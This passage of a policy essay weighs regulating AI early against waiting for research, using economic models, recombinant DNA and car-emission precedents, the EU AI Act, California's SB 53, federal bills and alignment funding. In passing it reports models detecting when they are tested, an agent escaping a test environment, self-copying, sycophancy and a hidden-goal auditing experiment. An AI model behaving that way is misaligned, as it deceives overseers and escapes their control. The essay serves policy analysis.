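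In the model, private companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors, or a ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. A regulator would need a rough idea of which uses could do the most damage, but not a technical method for making them safe.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the values they put into the model are hugely uncertain. Real adoption has been much quicker. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. The recommendation to go slowly also relies on the assumption that society learns just as quickly without using the technology.

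*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes nearly the opposite assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so no harm can be detected in that period if nobody uses AI.

Some invented numbers show what a difference this makes. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 35. Using it everywhere then loses 0.5 per period on average, and a planner who could never learn more would reject it. The planner's best choice changes once learning is possible:

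- **Learning from use, and AI can be withdrawn.** Using AI everywhere for one period reveals the truth at an expected cost of 0.5. There is a 70% chance that it is harmless and brings another 10, so the average result is a gain of 6.5.
- **Learning from use, and AI can't be withdrawn.** Using it everywhere loses 0.5 in both periods. It is better to start with half the economy and expand only if no harm appears, which gains about 1.1.
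- **Learning in a laboratory.** If tests could reveal the truth during the first period without anyone using AI, the planner should wait for them. The average gain is 7.

To find the general pattern, Gans compares each case with one in which the planner learns nothing. Optimists are planners who would adopt AI based on their current beliefs, and pessimists are those who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If AI can be withdrawn | If AI can't be withdrawn |
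|---|---|---|
| From using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may adopt some AI in order to learn |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change |

Like Gans, Ball expects much of the knowledge to come from use, remarking that nobody can think their way to safety. Some evidence for this comes from a study, described by Bengio and colleagues, in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so the tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists disruption to education and the replacement of workers as other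 harms that are hard to assess without real use.

Gans's argument, like Frazier's comparison with car safety, works much less well for catastrophes, because people have to survive a harm to learn from it. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as misinformation and lost jobs, so this limits the scope of his result without making it wrong.

His case for speed is also strongest when AI can be withdrawn. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans accepts that AI's effects may be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments that could reveal harm while there is still time to limit it. That seems sensible, although in his model a smaller experiment is less likely to detect the harm.

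Gans worries that companies will concentrate on a few AI designs, as the nuclear industry did when military needs shaped the choice of reactors. He therefore wants public money for kinds of AI that the market neglects. This is a good reason to fund research early even if a government also regulates early, because discovering that a design is dangerous does not help a regulator much if there is no safer alternative.

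### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both as it expands a technology and as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cannot reverse an expansion. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more if the technology succeeds or suffers less if it fails.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information, and it decides how much to raise the cap as evidence comes in. The company can expand as slowly as it likes within the cap.

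This policy is useful because the regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. If the company expands up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. If it stops short, it has probably learned something worrying, or expects that it might soon. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hesitate is a good reason for society to hesitate too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result, and that of the policies that match it, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

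The guarantee is only that the result will be at least as good as the regulator's own plan, which may be poor if the regulator is badly informed. Disclosure would therefore improve the speed limit, though the regulator can set one without it. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out the race between companies that worries Musk and Alexander. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

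In their model, slowing down preserves the option of stopping later, before the company has expanded too far. They note that it could also give safety researchers time to reduce the danger, and show that the speed limit still works if a dangerous technology can become safe over time. Safety in their model may come with time, whereas in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) it depends on how much computing power a laboratory devotes to safety research.

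In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the proposed pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and people had learned a great deal from building them.

What people learned is a fair point against the letter, and is the kind of benefit Gans describes. The lack of harm is much weaker evidence. In the worked example, the danger turns out not to exist four times out of five, so even a rule the government was right to pass would usually look unnecessary afterwards. A better test of the 2023 letter would be how much researchers could have expected, at the time, to learn in six months.

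## Which rules can be written before the technical answers exist

In the worked example, waiting was wise only if today's rule was poor. Ball expects today's rules to be poor because nobody knows which controls work on advanced AI. Some rules do depend on that knowledge, but many need only a way to recognise danger, and a few need hardly any technical knowledge.

### What a rule's authors need to know

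This table starts with the rules that need the least knowledge and ends with those that need the most:

| Kind of rule | What its authors need to know |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Which events and dangers officials should hear about |
| Disclosure | Which documents and test results would be informative |
| Inspection | How to recognise a problem in a developer's systems or records |
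| Duties triggered by a test result | A test that detects the danger, and the result at which to act |
| Performance targets | A measure of safety, the level to demand, and some reason to think developers can reach it |
| Prescriptive rules | A method that works, and that will still work on the next system |

Legislators who know almost nothing about AI can write a good whistleblower law, because the employee who reports a danger supplies the judgement they lack. An incident reporting law takes a little more thought, because it has to define an incident. If it counts only deaths, officials will never hear about the near misses.

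Some bills in the US Congress would have the government collect information now and leave other rules for later. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress the data it needs to regulate. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

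A legal duty triggered by a test result requires a way to measure danger. A law could, for instance, require extra security for any model that helps novices make a virus in a controlled trial. Safety tests are unreliable, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test that finds no dangerous ability may have missed one. But a test that does find one gives the government a good reason to act. A mediocre test may therefore be good enough for a rule that adds precautions after a bad result, while a rule that grants permission after a good result needs an excellent test.

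Performance targets leave the method to the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Inspectors could check this with a drill, but a drill would provide little evidence that the developer could stop a system that had already copied itself onto someone else's computers.

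Only prescriptive rules clearly need the technical answers that Ball says are missing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a law that requires developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers. Such a law would be easy to enforce, but it could soon be out of date, and a company might follow it without making its models any safer.

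Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure", and replacing them with more specific rules as people learn more. A principle takes little knowledge to write, but it leaves the regulator to decide whether a particular system is safe. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This seems reasonable, because an inspector can see that a company ignored its own test results without knowing how to design a better test. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators' expertise is limited for now, and urge governments to build it up quickly.

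### Easy to impose, hard to lift

Licences and moratoria don't fit into the table because imposing them takes much less knowledge than lifting them. The same is true of the halt that MIRI wants.

A permanent ban on artificial superintelligence avoids this difficulty, but it still needs a definition of superintelligence that an inspector can apply before anyone has built it. Members of Congress proposed such a ban in September 2026, along with a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

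A licensing requirement works like a moratorium with exceptions. Officials can refuse a licence without knowing much, but approving one means judging that the model is safe enough. If they can't make that judgement, the outcome depends on the law's default. Licensing stops development until somebody proves it safe, while a moratorium with an expiry date lets it resume unless somebody proves it dangerous. People who disagree about AI risk will want different defaults, and careful drafting can't resolve that disagreement.

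### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Biologists once restricted their own research before they knew whether it was dangerous. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that could copy it. Berg's group had no evidence that either had made anyone ill, but researchers observed the pause.

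In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more securely a laboratory had to contain it. They wanted riskier work to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines along these lines, which were binding on everyone it funded.

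The guidelines relied on guesses about risk, which research soon tested. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then ran an experiment much like the ones Berg's group had feared. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The mice did not catch the virus.

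NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and several more times over the next few years. By 1982 most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, had long since decided that the alarm was a mistake.

This history shows that rules can come before research. Some of the research that justified relaxing the rules took place in the secure laboratories they required. NIH began to undo the rules within three years, which is evidence against Ball's fear that early rules last for decades. That was easier because they were an agency's guidelines rather than a law. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and if it had passed one, biologists would probably have had to wait longer for the restrictions to be eased.

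The biologists had a great advantage over AI researchers because they already knew how to contain bacteria. Others had handled deadly germs for decades, so the biologists could write prescriptive rules based on those methods before they knew whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. There is much better evidence of danger from AI than there was from recombinant DNA in 1974, but containment is less reliable, as the agent that escaped from OpenAI's test environment showed.

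The research was also easier to interpret because *E. coli* was the same organism in 1979 as in 1974, so earlier experiments on it remained informative. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months. Most of the biologists worked in publicly funded laboratories, where NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. Berg later said that a similar meeting would be harder to hold once many scientists worked for companies. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1975 did.

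### Cars and the Clean Air Act of 1970

A government can also write a technology-forcing rule, which sets a target that nobody yet knows how to meet. The US Clean Air Act passed at the end of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year than 1970 models. Emissions of nitrogen oxides had to fall 90% below 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. The maximum fine was $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

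No manufacturer had proved that it could meet the pollution limits on a car that people would drive for 50,000 miles, and the industry said the deadlines were impossible. The government had reason to be sceptical, because in 1969 it had sued the big car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, a case they settled without admitting guilt.

The companies missed the original deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency at first refused to give them more time, but after a court told it to reconsider, it granted a one-year extension in 1973, with weaker limits in the meantime. More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress moved the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile.

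But most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and by the early 1980s the industry had largely achieved the 90% cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, about six years late. Without the law, this would probably have taken longer, because buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust that mostly benefited other people.

Like the car makers, AI companies know more than the government about what is feasible and have a commercial reason to say that strict targets are impossible, and much of the harm they might do would fall on other people. A demanding target could lead them to do research they would otherwise put off, but it would be hard to enforce on companies that matter to the economy. In practice, the government could not have closed down the car industry in 1975.

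The comparison with car exhaust fails on measurement. A technician can run a car on rollers and measure its exhaust in grams per mile, which means the same thing for every manufacturer. Nobody has a comparable unit for whether an AI system pursues the aims its users intend, so a law that demanded 90% less misalignment would be meaningless. Congress also had some reason for optimism, because engineers had been working on catalysts for car exhaust since the 1950s. And smog does its damage gradually, so cars that met the standard six years late still did a great deal of good, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance.

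Even a good measure can fail if a product behaves differently when tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same gases on ordinary roads. An AI inspector would need to see how models behave in normal use, which would require access to companies' records.

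### Europe's missing standards

The European Union tried to write ambitious rules first and have experts supply the methods later. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applicants, assess people for loans or help the police, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of these systems must:

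- look for risks throughout the system's life and reduce them;
- train and test it on suitable data;
- keep technical documents and automatic logs;
- explain to customers how to use it, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it;
- achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A company can't tell from the EU's AI Act whether 95% accuracy is appropriate for a program that screens job applicants, or how to measure that accuracy. Technical standards were supposed to answer such questions. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and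 a year later for regulated products.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the postponement in an amendment that was part of the Digital Omnibus package. It mainly cited the late standards, but also mentioned that guidance was late and that many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. Under its original plan, the duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the national governments dropped the link to readiness but kept the two dates as fixed deadlines. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have started.

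According to the official record, missing standards were the main reason for the delay, but they didn't make it legally necessary. The Act allowed companies to show compliance in other ways, and it let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards were late. The Commission had not done so, and it had also missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Politics also mattered. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the amendment was part of a wider effort to make EU rules cheaper to follow. The official documents don't show how long the delay would have been if the standards had been the only problem.

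Europe's legislature passed duties before anyone had settled how to meet them, and people who want research first can fairly cite it as an example. But hardly any of the missing work was alignment research. Standards committees were trying to agree on things such as record-keeping, data quality and risk management for fairly ordinary software. Walsh thought in 2017 that governments should regulate such systems at once, yet even the standards for these took years. The committees might not have started this work, though, without a law that depended on it.

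Europe's rules for the most capable general-purpose models did better. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for these duties in less than a year. The code relies heavily on each company to define its own risk thresholds and explain its safeguards, so the experts did not have to agree on how safe a model should be. The 2026 postponement left these duties in place.

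### California's SB 53

California went further in the same direction. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use at least 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state doesn't tell them what the framework should require.

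The law also sets up a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025), and it protects whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the annual framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". Legislators could write these provisions without knowing which controls work.

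A company's published promises give outsiders something to check. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards did not apply to this model. The law was useful because the framework was public, so outsiders could make a specific accusation. Its weakness was that OpenAI had written the framework and could interpret an unclear passage in its own favor.

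There is little official evidence of how well the incident reports have worked, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary until 2027. One likely problem is the definition of an incident, which mostly covers events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe, plus cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, that might not count as an incident.

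*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and Ball among its advisers, presents SB 53 as a way to resolve the evidence dilemma. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims and learns enough to write better laws. The report calls the law a "critical first step", but argues that California still has to get better at evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

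In September 2026, alarmed by incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue, Newsom ordered California agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The recommendations, released in November, would mandate independent oversight and enforceable safety standards, let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and limit the most alarming kinds of development, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Bullock, who had called restrictive rules premature in April, praised the report and noted that it included a ban on recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

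The state began with disclosure and proposed stricter rules once there was evidence of danger, which a supporter of early oversight could call a success. But it isn't clear that SB 53 produced that evidence. The best-known incident of the summer became public because Altman talked about it. If the state learned of the other incidents the same way, it might have reached the same conclusions without the law.

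### Three federal bills and what each would have to measure

Congress now has three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who would have to judge what:

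| Bill | Who examines the models | What the examiners must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, and whether it follows the plan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Whether a particular model is safe enough to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Whether a model meets government safety standards, even before internal use |

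The FRONTIER Act is closest to SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally signing on. Under the July version, developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

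Like SB 53, the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the July version for leaving technical standards out of the law. Instead, an auditor would certify that a large developer follows its own plan, and a government-licensed organisation would assess whether the very largest developers' plans are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk.

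Auditors can check compliance much as accountants check a company's books, but nobody can judge whether a plan is adequate without some idea of which controls work. So the FRONTIER Act leaves Ball's question to private organisations rather than Congress. This may be sensible, because they can change their minds faster than Congress can. But developers might favour whichever organisation is easiest to satisfy, and the government would have trouble noticing if it knew even less than the organisations it licensed.

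Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. The Act would at least replace the improvised procedure that Ball criticised with a legal one. But every approval would rely on a good test result, and today's tests are worst at providing that kind of evidence. Approval before release also wouldn't protect anyone from a model that causes harm while the developer is using it internally.

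The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, also covers internal use, and it requires the most knowledge. The government would write the safety standards, and its evaluators would work inside the companies. CAISI could also make developers set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow or on development inputs. Limits on inputs are easier because inspectors can count chips, though Carlsmith's figures show how quickly better algorithms can weaken them. To limit capability growth, CAISI would need a scale on which a 20% improvement means roughly the same thing from year to year, and AI benchmarks are poor at this because models soon reach the top scores.

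Another part of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, requires much less technical knowledge. A court would decide after the event whether a model did the damage, so Congress would not have to know in advance how to prevent it. Liability would also give developers a reason to look for controls themselves. This works when an agent breaks into a company's database, since the company can sue. It works badly when a disaster costs more than the developer can pay, and it would not work at all if the disaster destroyed the courts.

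All three bills would need methods that are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, arguing that its tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". It also argued that the framework listed duties without saying that they had to be met in sequence or what had to be done first. Outside audits are about to begin anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will have to decide what to check before Congress has specified it.

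Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, a very long wait given the pace of AI. They are right about the pace, but the government would need much of that time to write its standards. Europe asked for its standards more than a year before passing its law, allowed another two years before the high-risk duties applied, and still wasn't ready. A more practical schedule would start the reporting duties immediately and delay only the parts that need a measure of safety.

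The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders stopping models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For up to a year and a half, the Secretary might have to interpret that phrase without an official standard, and a company whose model had been stopped would not know what to fix.

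## What alignment funding has bought so far

People who want to fund alignment research before regulating AI research expect the funding to produce the safety standards that officials lack. Donors, governments and companies have funded this work for eleven years, long enough to see what kinds of controls it has produced.

### From $7 million to over $1 billion

The first grants were small. Kumar reported that the 37 winning teams could spread their $7 million over up to three years, which would average about $63,000 per team per year over the full period. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) contributed to that round and soon became the field's largest donor.

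*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history compiled from 323 documented events, reports that this donor's yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. The total jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was one general-support grant to OpenAI, which could spend it on any kind of research. Figures for safety funding therefore overstate the amount spent on safety research.

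Most of the growth is recent. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other donors are growing too. These are the largest philanthropic funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants:

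| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the numbers are guesses. The estimate for Longview, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, so it will have more to spend on safety if OpenAI does well.

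Much of this money doesn't go directly to research. *A genealogy of AI safety* itemises about $764 million in grants, of which $326 million went to field-building, including fellowships, government programmes and funds that pass money on to others. That may be sensible in a young field, but it pays for developing future researchers rather than safety controls.

Most of the recent grants are also too new to judge. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Another $10 million will help the prominent mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the second grant 12 days after the first conversation. It reports that there are more good projects than people available to work on them, so the shortage of researchers could limit what the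 new money achieves.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Governments pay for alignment research on a smaller scale. In July 2025, Britain launched a fund of over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

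The AI Security Institute reported that more than 800 applicants from 42 countries had asked for grants, and that it invited 101 of them to submit full proposals. About 7.5% of applicants were successful, compared with about 12% in 2015. Many of the rejected projects were probably weak, but a government that wanted to spend more would have had plenty of applications to choose from. The large number of applicants is compatible with Coefficient Giving's shortage if most of them lack the experience to lead a project.

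The government said a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute later said on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Alignment research may take decades, so it needs steadier funding.

*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But it counts only itemised grants, which total $335 million for 2024 through mid-2026. Coefficient Giving's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, so philanthropy has very likely provided more money than governments since then.

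### What companies spend

AI companies generally don't publish their alignment budgets, but their spending on data centres and other equipment is easier to find. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the latest forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. That is about $2 billion a day, which is more than philanthropists are expected to give to AI safety all year.

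The comparison is a little unfair. The companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and it leaves out the salaries of their safety staff. Some of the new chips will also run safety experiments, and safety need not cost as much as capability. Still, although philanthropic funding alone is now well above Fox's 2025 upper bound for worldwide funding, it remains about 1/400 of what four companies are investing.

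### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to spend, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured on aligning superintelligence. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within that time and to produce evidence that would convince other experts.

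The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a lot of computing power to expand its work. People can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, so other AI systems would help evaluate it during training. Researchers would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the system. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the worst problems.

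The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In May 2024 he and Sutskever left, and the company reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people.

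OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It later said that it was still keeping its commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company. OpenAI's original announcement gives this description some support, since the company said there that many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety in general.

The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If it meant 5% a year and OpenAI's computing power doubled annually, the team's share of the company's total would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

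In December 2023 the team published a test of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with a superintelligent one. It used a model about as able as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, which then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The result was encouraging, but the experiment did not test what happens when the stronger model tries to mislead its supervisor.

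Ball had warned that research money is of little use without chips, and the Superalignment team was short of them even inside a company that owned a great many. A law could require companies to report how much computing power they use for safety research. Legislators would have to define safety research, which is difficult, but they would not have to solve alignment first.

### What a regulator could require now

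In 2015, a regulator who wanted an AI developer to demonstrate safety could have asked for little beyond ordinary software testing. The field has since produced training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, ways to look inside models, and company safety frameworks. Some of these would be much more useful in a regulation than others.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in Schuett and colleagues' example of a bad rule, came partly from safety research. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised until the program gave it high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip, although nobody had written down exactly what a backflip was. The method helps in cases like the robot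 vacuum cleaner, where the programmer could recognise a clean floor but had written the wrong goal.

Developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or methods descended from it, on most chatbots. It made the models much more useful to customers, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, and a law requiring it would change little. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its existing alignment methods would "not scale to superintelligence", because people won't be able to judge what such a system does. Even with today's models, training on people's approval can teach a model to please them when it ought to disagree.

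Among other problems, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that language models have been involved in suicides and have sometimes encouraged vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. Casper and Mindermann were two of the lead writers of the July report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including company researchers and government officials.

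A simpler method is to filter harmful material out of the data before training. Casper and Mindermann consider this the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. They also think the science of preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and developers' failure to adopt safeguards. A legislature could require such filters now, and waiting for more research would be hard to justify.

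Tests for dangerous abilities are probably the most useful thing alignment funding has produced for regulators. Some are sets of questions or hacking exercises. Others are controlled trials that compare people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary tools. The difference between the groups is the marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure.

These tests have changed how companies release models. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. According to Casper and Mindermann, several developers now report that they can't rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. A law could require extra precautions after such a result.

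But good laboratory results are a poor guide to the worst a model might do elsewhere. AI agents are consistently less reliable at real work than their test scores suggest. Developers also improve quickly on new tests, sometimes by gaming them. Casper and Mindermann describe auditing as still immature, although decisions about systems worth billions of dollars depend on it.

Interpretability could eventually avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't rely only on a model's answers. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. However, the model's designers knew there was a hidden goal to find, whereas an inspector who finds none in a commercial model can't be sure that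 none exists. A regulator could require developers to give auditors access to a model's internals and training data, but could not yet require proof that the model has no bad aims.

Company safety frameworks, like those that SB 53 requires, name the abilities a company would consider dangerous and the safeguards it would add if tests found them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023, and ARC Evals, now called METR, helped develop the idea. Requiring companies to publish and follow a framework would have meant little before tests for dangerous abilities existed. People who favor funding research first can fairly count these frameworks as a success, though companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

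It is hard to say how much of this progress came from grants. Donors helped pay for some of the work on testing. Open Philanthropy also gave about $25 million from 2021 to 2023 to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, though papers on the main branch of interpretability rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Companies did much of that work. Some efforts failed, including MIRI's research push.

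### Which research serves which policy

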